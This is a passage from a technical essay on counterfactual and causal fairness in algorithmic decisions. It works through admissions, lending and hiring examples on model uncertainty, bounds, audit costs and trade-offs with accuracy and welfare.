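| Unrelated | U₀ ≤ 0.6 | U₁ ≤ 0.4 | 36 of 60 | 16 of 40 |
| Reversed | U > 0.4 | U ≤ 0.4 | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 |

All three models predict the same admission rates, even in an experiment that assigned people to groups at random. But which applicants the college treats unfairly depends on the model. In the "same order" model, a third of the rejected applicants from group 1 lost a place because of their group. In the "reversed" model, every decision about group 1 would have been different if the applicant's group had been different. The choice of model plays the same role here as the unknown correlation in Silva's example of two possible scores.

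Kusner and colleagues recommend treating the parts of a causal model that data can't test as conjectures, and revising them if someone later measures a hidden variable and the results contradict the model. This is sensible for researchers, but a rejected applicant needs an answer before those measurements exist.

### When path-specific effects cannot be estimated

Suppose the college allows group membership to influence admission through preparation but not through coaching. An analyst then asks how many members of group 1 would be admitted with their actual preparation and the coaching they would have had in group 0.

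In group 0, the 60 rejected applicants would still lack preparation. The 40 admitted applicants would have it, but they would keep their places only if they also attended a good school. All 40 would have attended one in the "same order" model, 24 in the "unrelated" model and none in the "reversed" model. The data therefore don't determine even the average effect.

The difficulty arises because schooling lies on both the fair path and the unfair path. The analyst has to combine the schooling a person would have in one group with the schooling the same person would have in the other, and nobody can observe how often those two values occur together. The earlier admissions example avoided this problem only because its equation, schooling = 8 − 4A, gave everyone in a group the same schooling.

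At Berkeley, the direct path from sex to admission and the path through department choice separate at sex. The average direct effect could therefore be calculated from the admissions table if no hidden factor affected both department choice and admission. Kusner and colleagues note that assuming certain counterfactuals are independent can make some path-specific effects estimable, but not all.

### Working with several models

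Designers can look for a classifier that is roughly fair under every plausible causal model, as Russell, Kusner, Loftus and Silva proposed in *When Worlds Collide* (2017). According to *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, their method uses several hand-built causal models at once during training and requires approximate counterfactual fairness.

When causal models disagree, an adjustment that is exactly fair under one can be unfair under another, which is a reason to settle for approximate fairness. Suppose a lender's applicants in group 1 score 3 points lower on average than those in group 0. One model attributes the whole gap to group membership. Another attributes 1 point to group membership and 2 points to family wealth, which is related to the group but not caused by it. Adding 3 points to the scores of group 1 is exactly fair under the first model but gives them 2 points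 too many under the second. If the lender adds 2 points instead, changing a person's group changes their adjusted score by 1 point under either model.

The lender could halve that difference by giving the adjusted score half as much weight in its decision. A rule that adds up weighted inputs would have to ignore the score to be exactly fair under both models. Protecting against more models can therefore mean discarding useful information, and the protection still fails if the correct model is not on the list.

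### Sensitivity to hidden common causes

A designer can also keep one causal diagram and check how wrong it would have to be to affect the fairness assessment. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, calculate the worst-case change in counterfactual fairness for a given strength of hidden common causes. They give a fast procedure for a hidden cause shared by two variables and a more general one for larger sets of variables.

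In the example of the 3-point gap, a lender that adds 3 points assumes that no hidden factor contributes to the gap. If family wealth accounts for up to h of those points, the adjustment is too large by up to h points. A lender that can tolerate an error of 1 point only has to defend the claim that h is at most 1, which is easier than defending the claim that h is 0.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues found that predictors trained for counterfactual fairness lost less fairness than ordinary predictors did, even when the hidden causes were strong. This held whether or not the ordinary predictors used the protected attribute. The result supports attempting a causal correction even with an imperfect model, but a lender cannot use it to determine how strong the hidden causes are in its own data.

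### Bounds

Instead of choosing a model, an analyst can report the whole range of answers that the data allow. Wu and colleagues developed bounds for counterfactual fairness in 2019. The simplest kind of bound needs only two admission rates. If a share p of people would be admitted as members of group 0 and a share q as members of group 1, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share admitted in both cases ≤ min(p, q)

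For the college, p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, so the share lies between 0 and 40%. The college would have admitted between 20 and 60 of the 60 rejected applicants from group 1 if they had been members of group 0. The "same order" and "reversed" models give these two extremes.

The smallest possible share of changed decisions always equals the gap between the two rates, so it is zero when the rates are equal. The bounds are also often wide. If a college admits half of each group, anywhere from none to all of its decisions could depend on the applicant's group. An analyst can narrow the range by adding assumptions, for example that nobody benefits from belonging to group 1. In the college's case, that assumption leaves 20 as the only possible answer.

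### Uncertain diagrams

Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different causal diagrams, according to *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. Programs can search for diagrams that fit the data, but the data often can't determine which way an arrow points. For example, if A and C are related only through B, the data fit A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C equally well.

A paper published in January 2026 reports how much an audit's result varies across plausible causal diagrams. The user first states what is known, such as that income cannot affect a person's sex. A program then resamples the data up to 100 times, searches for diagrams each time, and recalculates the counterfactuals under every diagram it finds.

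One test used 1,000 artificial people with two features, X₁ and X₂. The table gives the share of people rejected by a logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, who would be approved if A changed from 0 to 1.

| Restriction on the diagram | Average | 95% range across diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| The features do not affect A | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| A does not directly affect X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |
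| A does not directly affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

Every row uses the same classifier and data. An auditor who knows only that the features do not affect A would find strong discrimination, while one who rules out a direct effect on X₁ would find almost none.

The method gives a clearer answer on the COMPAS data. If race, age and sex are not effects of other variables or of one another, 42.2% of the white defendants whom one classifier rated unlikely to reoffend would have received the opposite rating if they had been Black. This figure varied only from 41.7% to 42.3% across diagrams. For another classifier, it was 28.8% across all diagrams.

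Such narrow ranges can give a false impression of certainty. They account for disagreement about the arrows, but the method assumes no hidden common causes and fits linear equations to every diagram. A wrong equation could produce the same mistaken answer in all the diagrams.

Designers sometimes need much less than a full causal diagram. The same paper describes a 2022 method by Zuo and colleagues that, even when some arrows in the diagram are uncertain, can find features the protected attribute does not affect. A fair predictor can use these features, but there may be few of them, as at Kusner and colleagues' first level of assumptions.

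### Group labels and close matches

GPF-FAE (Wang and colleagues) and CEC (Popoola and Sheppard) avoid causal models by comparing the feature attributions of similar people from two groups.

| Check | Group labels | Recorded outcomes | Similar people in another group | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Equalized odds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPF-FAE | Yes | No | Yes | No |
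| CEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual fairness | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Every check in the table needs group labels, including the comparison of approval rates. A lender that does not record race can't avoid needing them by choosing another check from the table. It could test whether changing the name on an application changes the decision, but that reveals less.

Close matches become rare as the number of features grows. Suppose each feature is an independent yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally common. The chance that a random person matches an applicant on every feature is 1 in 32 with 5 features and 1 in 32,768 with 15. Among 200 people, the applicant would have about six exact matches with 5 features and almost certainly none with 15.

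A shortage of people to match from affected Wang and colleagues' test on German Credit. A model with 15 features, built to be fair, scored 0.525 with 200 people to match from and 0.708 with 1,000.

Both scores pass, and 0.525 does not indicate mild unfairness, because a p-value would average 0.5 if the two groups' attributions were independent samples from the same distribution. Scores are near 1 on other datasets because good matching makes the two sets of attributions more alike than independent samples would be.

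CEC matches people on fewer features, but the matched person must also have the same label. Suppose a bank has 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 300 are women, and 30% of each sex defaulted. The 210 men who defaulted can then be matched only with the 90 women who defaulted. The method can reject matches that are too far apart, but the audit then leaves out the unmatched people, who are likely to be those with unusual finances.

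More detailed groups make the shortage worse. With two sexes, five racial groups and two labels, the bank would have to divide its records into 20 pools. Popoola and Sheppard tested only two groups at a time and acknowledge that the number of comparisons grows quickly. Small groups also make approval rates less reliable, but this problem is milder. With 100 applicants and an approval rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, regardless of how many features the bank records.

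### How long an audit takes

Calculating approval rates takes one pass through the decisions, with two running totals for each group. An ordinary computer can do this for a million applicants in about a second or less.

Wang and colleagues timed GPF-FAE on logistic regression models, using a single processor core. They compared SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, with integrated gradients and another gradient method. The table shows the times for six of their nine datasets. The number of subsets is how many feature combinations an exact Shapley calculation would have to consider.

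| Dataset | Features in the model | Subsets of features | SHAP (seconds) | Integrated gradients (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4 | 16 | 3.4 | 0.11 |
| LSAT | 6 | 64 | 9.4 | 0.15 |
| Dutch census | 10 | 1,024 | 69.1 | 0.15 |
| Adult | 11 | 2,048 | 128.8 | 0.25 |
| German Credit | 16 | 65,536 | 134.1 | 0.11 |
| Credit card default | 23 | 8,388,608 | 145.4 | 0.14 |

Across all nine datasets, the average running time was 84.7 seconds with SHAP and about 0.25 seconds with either gradient method. The SHAP times rise quickly up to 11 features and then hardly at all, probably because the program examines only a limited sample of feature subsets once there are too many to cover.

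For a yearly audit, 85 seconds is negligible. The time matters more if a developer wants to repeat the measurement throughout training. Wang and colleagues trained their neural networks for 300 iterations. At 84.7 seconds per measurement, measuring after each iteration would take about 7 hours in total, compared with a total of 75 seconds using gradients.

The gradient methods gave almost the same scores as SHAP, with correlations close to 1 on every dataset. However, the comparison used logistic regression, which is an easy test because each feature has a single fixed weight. Gradient methods also need a model whose score changes smoothly with its inputs, so they don't work with ordinary decision trees. SHAP works with any model.

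### How much longer training takes

Training a model for consistent attributions takes more computing time because the program has to recalculate the attributions as the model changes. Popoola and Sheppard approximate each integrated gradient with 32 steps between the baseline and the applicant, and do this for both people in every pair. Running the steps one at a time would make training about 32 times slower. They estimate that running them in parallel on graphics processors reduces this to three to five times the standard training time.

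Their earlier method, which explains each score against two groups' baselines, typically uses 8 or 16 steps. Popoola and Sheppard estimate that it makes training slower by about the same factor. Both methods add computation only during training, so the finished model makes decisions as quickly as one trained without them.

Kusner and colleagues' FairLearning algorithm takes computing time both in training and for each new applicant. It infers each person's background by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves repeatedly from one possible value to another and spends more time on the more probable ones. If a law school drew 500 samples for each of the 17,432 students in the training data, it would have to train the predictor on 8.7 million records. It would then have to draw new samples for every applicant. Halving the random error takes four times as many independent samples.

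Stronger causal assumptions about how grades arise can reduce computing time. At Kusner and colleagues' third level of assumptions, each feature equals a predicted value plus an error. The program finds the error by subtracting the predicted value from the observed one, so it needs no sampling.

### How hard the exact calculations are

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, worked out when a program can calculate Shapley values exactly in polynomial time, with a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They proved that many cases are #P-hard, which means they are at least as hard as counting all the ways to satisfy a logical formula. A polynomial-time method for any of these cases would prove that P = NP, so every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve.

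| Assumption about the features | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | Linear regression, decision trees | Logistic regression, neural networks with sigmoid activations |
| Related through one common variable (naive Bayes) | | Even trivial classifiers, as well as linear and logistic regression |
| Distributed exactly as in a set of records | | Several kinds of model, including decision trees |

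When the features are independent, calculating Shapley values is as hard as calculating the model's average prediction. Van den Broeck and colleagues show how to recover the values from a modest number of such averages, taken under slightly altered probabilities, without going through every subset of features. A linear model's average prediction is easy to find because it equals the prediction for a person with average features. This equality doesn't generally hold for logistic regression, which bends the weighted sum into an S-shaped curve.

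These results apply to computing exact values in the worst case. SHAP can still produce estimates in two minutes, but the results explain why auditors usually work with estimates and why it is tempting to assume that features are independent. That assumption is least plausible in fairness audits, where the main concern is often how the protected attribute relates to its proxies.

Counterfactuals are easier to calculate than this might suggest, once the causal model is complete. Han and colleagues represent the actual and the imagined world in one diagram, called a twin network. Each variable that has a cause appears twice, once for each world, and the two worlds share the background variables. The computing time depends on treewidth, a measure of how densely the variables are connected. If the original diagram has treewidth w, the twin network's is at most 2w + 1.

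With yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, standard methods need tables of up to 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries for an ordinary question and up to 2²², or about 4.2 million, for a counterfactual. Han and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual requires at most roughly the square of the computation needed for an ordinary question. In their experiments on random models, the average difference was smaller than this limit.

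### Fair policies as linear programs

Finding the best policy that satisfies a causal criterion can also be quick. Nilforoshan and colleagues let d(x) be the chance of admission for an applicant with features x, including their group. If p(x) is the share of such applicants, u(x) the benefit of admitting one, and b the share of applicants the college has room for, the college's problem is to

maximize Σ p(x) u(x) d(x) subject to Σ p(x) d(x) ≤ b and 0 ≤ d(x) ≤ 1

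This is a linear program, because the unknown chances d(x) are only multiplied by known numbers and added up. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness, counterfactual equalized odds and conditional principal fairness each add only linear conditions. Conditional principal fairness is a version of principal fairness that compares people with similar features.

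Counterfactual predictive parity is slightly harder. It compares graduation rates among rejected applicants, and the policy determines both how many people the college rejects and how many of them would have graduated. The resulting condition is quadratic, but fixing one of the decision variables makes it linear, so one can solve a series of linear programs instead.

For the college in the school example, counterfactual fairness would add this condition for members of group 1 who did not attend a good school:

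d(other school, group 1) = s × d(good school, group 0) + (1 − s) × d(other school, group 0)

Here s is the chance that such an applicant would have attended a good school as a member of group 0. It is 1/3 in the "same order" model, 0.6 in the "unrelated" model and 1 in the "reversed" model. A computer can find the best policy for any of these values, but the college cannot determine from the admissions data which value to use.

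## Tensions with accuracy and with people's welfare

A college can compute the best admissions policy that satisfies a causal criterion, but that policy often admits different students from those the college would choose without the criterion. Under the criterion, the college's predictions may match recorded results less closely, and applicants may be worse off. Either can happen without the other. Predictions that match the records less closely sometimes harm nobody, and they can even be closer to the truth when discrimination has distorted the records.

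### Where the loss of accuracy comes from

Suppose an employer wants to predict how much each salesperson will sell. Sales depend on skill (U) and on group membership, because some customers prefer to buy from members of group 1:

Y = U + A

Counterfactual fairness can make predictions less accurate. In a simple example, a person's sales equal U + A, where U is skill and A is group membership. A is 0 or 1 with equal probability and is independent of U. An employer who knows both U and A can predict sales without error. A counterfactually fair prediction must be the same whichever group the person belongs to. The fair prediction with the lowest mean squared error is U + 0.5. It is wrong by 0.5 for everyone, so its mean squared error is 0.25.

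Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, generalize this calculation. They prove that perfect counterfactual fairness adds at least this much to the mean squared error:

Var(A) × E_U[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²]

If a share p of people belong to group 1, the variance of A is p(1 − p), so the formula gives 0.25 × 1² = 0.25 for the sales example. Errors for a minority can be large even when the average loss is small. If only 10% of people belong to group 1, the loss falls to 0.09, but the best fair prediction is then U + 0.1, which is wrong by 0.1 for members of group 0 and by 0.9 for members of group 1.

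In the red car example, race affects which cars people like but not how many accidents they have, so the difference inside the brackets is zero, and so is the loss. The loss depends on how the protected attribute affects the label, not on how strongly it affects the features.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the weighted average of a person's actual and counterfactual predictions, described earlier, is the most accurate fair predictor if the ordinary predictions are the best possible. The proof assumes that the background is independent of the attribute and can be inferred exactly from a person's features and group, so each person has only one possible counterfactual.

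They also calculate the effect of getting the counterfactuals wrong. Suppose the employer predicts sales from last year's figures, which follow the same equation, and misjudges each person's counterfactual figure by up to 0.2. The mean squared error could then rise from 0.25 to 0.36, and changing a person's group could change their prediction by up to 0.2.

Partial fairness can add much less error than perfect fairness. If the employer averages the fair and the ordinary prediction, the effect of group membership falls from 1 to 0.5, and the mean squared error is 0.0625, a quarter of the error under perfect fairness. Zhou and colleagues tested such mixtures on simulated law school data, and their method had lower error than earlier methods at the same level of fairness.

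For classifiers that output probabilities, the loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes a prediction more heavily the lower the probability it gave the actual outcome. The extra loss from requiring fairness equals the information that group membership still provides about the label once the background is known. Suppose people with the same background repay loans 90% of the time in group 0 and 70% of the time in group 1, and the groups are equal in size. A fair predictor gives them all 80%, which raises the cross-entropy from 0.468 to 0.500.

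The effect on applicants depends on the bank's threshold. A bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying makes the same decisions with either predictor. A bank with a 75% threshold would reject everyone in group 1 using the ordinary predictions and approve everyone using the fair ones.

### Which causal routes cost the most

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) divide the loss of accuracy among causal pathways. They remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects of the protected attribute one after another, record how much the error grows at each step, and average each effect's increase over all six possible orders, as in a Shapley value. For each effect, they then compare how much removing it narrows the gap between groups with how much error it adds.

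They applied the method to 2018 census data on government employees, predicting the logarithm of salary. Removing an effect never reduced the error. Removing the indirect effect of sex, through education, work and family status, increased the error most. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gap most for each unit of added error, so a salary tool could stop distinguishing between men and women with the same qualifications with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

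Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that causal fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. Other researchers have found the trade-off negligible, but often when using equalized odds or calibration as the fairness criterion. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, though not always counterfactual fairness, so a good predictor may need little correction to meet equalized odds.

The opening example in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* overstates the accuracy lost to fairness because its predictors have no constant term. For a direct effect of 1, it gives a loss of 0.5, but adding 0.5 to every prediction would reduce this to 0.25, as in the sales example. The method behind the census results removes only average effects, and requiring fairness for each person could reduce accuracy more.

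### What consistent attributions cost

Training a model to give consistent attributions also restricts it, although no formula predicts how much accuracy it loses. Popoola and Sheppard report two measures of performance for their CEC method. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person with a positive label above a randomly chosen person with a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

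| Dataset | AUC, ordinary model | AUC, trained with CEC | F1, ordinary model | F1, trained with CEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.735 ± 0.032 | 0.693 ± 0.091 | 0.826 ± 0.008 | 0.815 ± 0.017 |
| Adult | 0.907 ± 0.002 | 0.876 ± 0.009 | 0.678 ± 0.005 | 0.656 ± 0.066 |
| Synthetic | 0.992 ± 0.002 | 0.996 ± 0.005 | 0.937 ± 0.009 | 0.951 ± 0.010 |
| US mortgages | 0.998 ± 0.001 | 0.995 ± 0.078 | 0.989 ± 0.003 | 0.968 ± 0.090 |

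The AUC fell most clearly on the Adult data, by 0.031, which is more than three times the spread between runs. On German Credit it fell by 0.042, but the runs varied so much that this average is uncertain by about 0.04. The F1 scores for German Credit are even less informative, because the trained model scored lower than a model that approves everyone.

The mortgage figures must contain a mistake. AUC can't exceed 1, so five runs that average 0.995 can't have a standard deviation of 0.078. The maximum is about 0.011.

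Popoola and Sheppard also checked whether any rival beat the CEC method on F1, equalized odds and the CEC score at once. None did in 20 tests, whereas at least one rival beat the ordinary model in seven of them. They acknowledge that this comparison favours a method trained for all three measures.

### Admission by lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues compare policies by their results for people, such as how many students graduate. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with room for half of them. A third of the applicants belong to group 1. As in the earlier example of path-specific fairness, race affects educational opportunities (E), and through them preparation (M) and test scores (T):

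E = 1 − A + noise

M = E + noise

T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E × M + 7 × noise

The equations imply an average score of 60 in group 0 and 51 in group 1. Better-prepared students are more likely to graduate, but the college sees only each applicant's group and score.

Nilforoshan and colleagues calculated the college's best admissions policy under each of five causal fairness criteria, counting each admitted member of group 1 as worth an extra quarter of a graduate. In every case, another policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more members of group 1. Under counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, the college had to give every applicant the same 50% chance of admission.

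A smaller example shows how a fairness criterion can force a lottery. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 places.

| Applicants | Group 0 | Group 1 | Chance of graduating if admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 60 | 40 | 80% |
| Low score | 40 | 60 | 40% |

Race affects different people's scores differently, so nobody's counterfactual score is certain. In group 0, a high scorer would have had a 60% chance of a high score as a member of group 1, and a low scorer would have had a 10% chance. In group 1, the corresponding chances of a high score as a member of group 0 are 90% and 40%. Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance they would have had in the other group. The argument then runs as follows:

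1. Take the applicants with the best chance of admission, say the high scorers in group 0.
2. Their chance must equal a weighted average of the chances of high and low scorers in group 1.
3. Neither of those chances can be higher than the best one, so both must equal it.
4. The low scorers in group 0 must also have an average of the same two chances, so theirs is the same too.

A lottery for 100 places among 200 applicants gives everyone a 50% chance of admission. On average, it admits 50 members of group 1 and produces 60 graduates. The college could instead admit 45 high scorers from group 0 and, from group 1, all 40 high scorers and 15 low scorers. This policy would admit 55 members of group 1 and produce 74 graduates. Anyone who values graduation, diversity or both would prefer it, so it strongly Pareto dominates the lottery.

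Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that if the college also considered a feature that race does not affect, such as age, it could treat applicants of different ages differently but would still have to ignore their scores.

### Why efficient policies rarely satisfy the criteria

Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove, more generally, that for almost every distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness (including counterfactual fairness) is strongly Pareto dominated.

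The proof starts from the fact that, if stakeholders rank the applicants within each group in the same order, an efficient policy sets one cutoff per group and admits everyone above it. With two groups, the number of places determines one cutoff once the college has chosen the other, so a single fairness condition is enough to fix both.

Counterfactual equalized odds requires admission rates to match across groups both among applicants who would graduate and among those who would not. Cutoffs that meet one of these conditions meet the other only by coincidence. "Almost every" allows for such coincidences, but a distribution chosen at random has zero probability of producing one, just as a dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point.

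Counterfactual predictive parity imposes fewer conditions, so an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that no efficient policy can do so in some common cases where the group the college wants to help has a lower graduation rate.

The theorem does not establish how much better the alternative is. The alternative might produce thousands more graduates or only one, so a college would have to estimate the difference from its own data.

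### How far the results depend on their assumptions

The lottery result holds only when counterfactuals are uncertain. Suppose that belonging to group 1 lowered every applicant's score by exactly 9 points. An applicant from group 1 who scored 55 would then always have scored 64 in group 0. The college would have to make the same decision in both cases, but it could still treat applicants of different ability differently. Cutoffs of 51 for group 1 and 60 for group 0 would be counterfactually fair, as would any other pair in which group 1's cutoff is 9 points lower.

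The simulation comes close to this case. Moving an applicant from group 1 to group 0 raises both E and M by 1, so the score rises by 9 + E + M, which differs between applicants. The variation comes entirely from the term E × M. Without it, every applicant would gain 8 points, and the college could select by score again. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention the exception for constant shifts but expect real effects of race to vary between people.

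That expectation is reasonable, but the result also depends on requiring exact equality. If the shift were 9 points, give or take 1, an applicant 10 points above the cutoff would be almost certain of admission in either group. Cutoffs 9 points apart would be very nearly fair for most people, but the exact definition would still require a lottery. This is a good reason to use an approximate version of the criterion.

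Uncertain counterfactuals also explain why Zhou and colleagues find a limited loss of accuracy, while Nilforoshan and colleagues find that decisions reduce to a lottery. Zhou and colleagues assume that everyone has a single counterfactual, so a fair predictor only has to reconcile two predictions for each person. Kusner and colleagues' FairLearning algorithm can avoid a lottery because its averaged scores need not meet the exact definition of counterfactual fairness.

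The lottery result also assumes that the policy must be fair for every combination of observed features. If it only had to be fair on average across all applicants, the college in the small example could admit 50 high scorers from group 0, plus 40 high scorers and 10 low scorers from group 1. That gives 76 graduates, and no other policy improves on both graduation and diversity. However, the general theorem usually applies again once the fairness condition must hold separately for two kinds of applicant.

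The third assumption concerns what people want. In the simulation, stakeholders value graduation and diversity and disagree only about how much weight to give diversity. The theorem also covers other preferences, but only if everyone agrees which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each group. Real stakeholders may disagree about this. Given two applicants with the same score, one stakeholder might prefer the poorer applicant and another might prefer the better musician.

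The simulation also counts only graduates whom the college admitted, although rejected applicants can graduate elsewhere. In its equations, admission raises the chance of graduating from 38% to 50% for an applicant whose preparation is 0, but only from 92% to 95% for one whose preparation is 3. Maximizing the total number of graduates, from this college or any other, would mean admitting the applicants whose chances rise most. By that standard, a lottery may do better than admitting the highest scorers.

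The theorem also leaves out stakeholders who value fair treatment for its own sake. Gaining 14 extra graduates does not obviously resolve the complaint of an applicant who lost a place because of her race. The theorem shows that respecting such complaints means giving up other benefits, but it can't show that the loss is too great.

### Replies and alternatives

Silva rejects the expectation behind the theorem, though without discussing the theorem itself. Counterfactual fairness limits the information a prediction may use, and in Silva's view anyone who expects it to guarantee Pareto optimality has "seriously misunderstood it". A college could predict applicants' first-year grades fairly and then allocate places by a separate rule, for example one that reserves some places for disadvantaged students.

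Separating predictions from decisions doesn't remove the conflict. If the college admits everyone whose fair prediction exceeds a single cutoff, its decisions are counterfactually fair and the theorem applies to them. If it adds a rule that depends on race, the theorem may no longer apply, but the decisions about some applicants will then depend on their race. The reply works best for someone who wants fair predictions and is willing to judge the final decisions by another standard.

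Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the fairness constraint and state directly how much the college values diversity. The college would then choose the policy with the best expected results. They acknowledge that the college would have to estimate the effects of its decisions and find out what people prefer. The resulting policy also usually sets a different cutoff for each group, which American law could treat as disparate treatment.

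*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (Enouen, Sun and Liu, 2023) uses the same admissions example to propose a measure called "no-worse-off", which compares a fairness measure under the college's policy with its value if the college admitted nobody. Many Pareto-efficient policies pass this test, but it is a much weaker requirement because a college could pass while leaving existing inequality unchanged.

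Another approach treats fairness as one of several goals. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for policies that balance fair decisions, fair results and the decision maker's own objective. On Belgian car insurance data, their method improved both kinds of fairness with a modest loss of revenue.

Sometimes no policy can make both decisions and results fair. Suppose a training course raises the chance of finding a job from 30% to 50% in group 0 and from 10% to 25% in group 1. Even if everyone in group 1 takes the course and nobody in group 0 does, group 1 has a 25% chance of finding a job, compared with 30% for group 0. Bian and colleagues work out when a policy can equalize results, and look for the best compromises when none can.

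### When the label is the problem

All these accuracy measures treat the recorded label as correct. Suppose Y = U + A describes performance ratings instead of sales, and supervisors give members of group 1 an extra point that they did not earn. True performance is U. The ordinary predictor reproduces the ratings perfectly, but its mean squared error against true performance is 0.5. The fair prediction, U + 0.5, has an error of 0.25 and ranks everyone correctly. It is therefore a more accurate prediction of true performance, even though it matches the ratings less closely.

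Plečko and Bareinboim note that in some rulings of the European Court of Justice, a loss of accuracy has helped to justify a practice as a business necessity. An employer with biased ratings could present the 0.25 as accuracy lost to fairness, even though the fair predictor was the better one. A court would have to ask how supervisors produced the ratings before it could interpret the figure.

Silva makes the strongest case against judging classifiers by how accurately they predict recorded outcomes, writing that predicting a biased outcome as it stands can be "a perversion" of what machine learning is for. The criticism is most convincing for labels that record somebody's judgement, such as ratings, arrests or past admissions decisions. For example, a college that trains a model on its past decisions doesn't know which of its rejections were mistakes.

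A loan default is different because it really happens, even when discrimination causes it. Suppose the bank requires a 75% predicted chance of repayment, and members of group 1 repay 70% of the time instead of 90% because employers discriminate against them. The fair predictor overestimates their chance of repaying at 80%, so the bank now lends to them. Of 100 such borrowers, 70 repay and 30 default. If a default harms a borrower three times as much as a repaid loan helps, the harm outweighs the benefit, 90 to 70.

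Silva's proposal to share such losses through public or charitable funds could change this result. In the example, discrimination accounts for 20 of the 30 defaults. If a fund therefore covered two-thirds of each defaulter's loss, the harm would fall from 90 to 30 and the loans would do more good than harm. Without a fund, the borrowers themselves bear much of the harm that results from a fair prediction.

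A bank acting alone could follow another of Silva's suggestions and screen out extreme risks using ordinary predictions, then rank the remaining applicants by their fair scores. This would protect some people from loans they are very unlikely to repay. But an applicant who fails the screen because of discrimination might have passed it as a member of another group, so the procedure as a whole would not be counterfactually fair.
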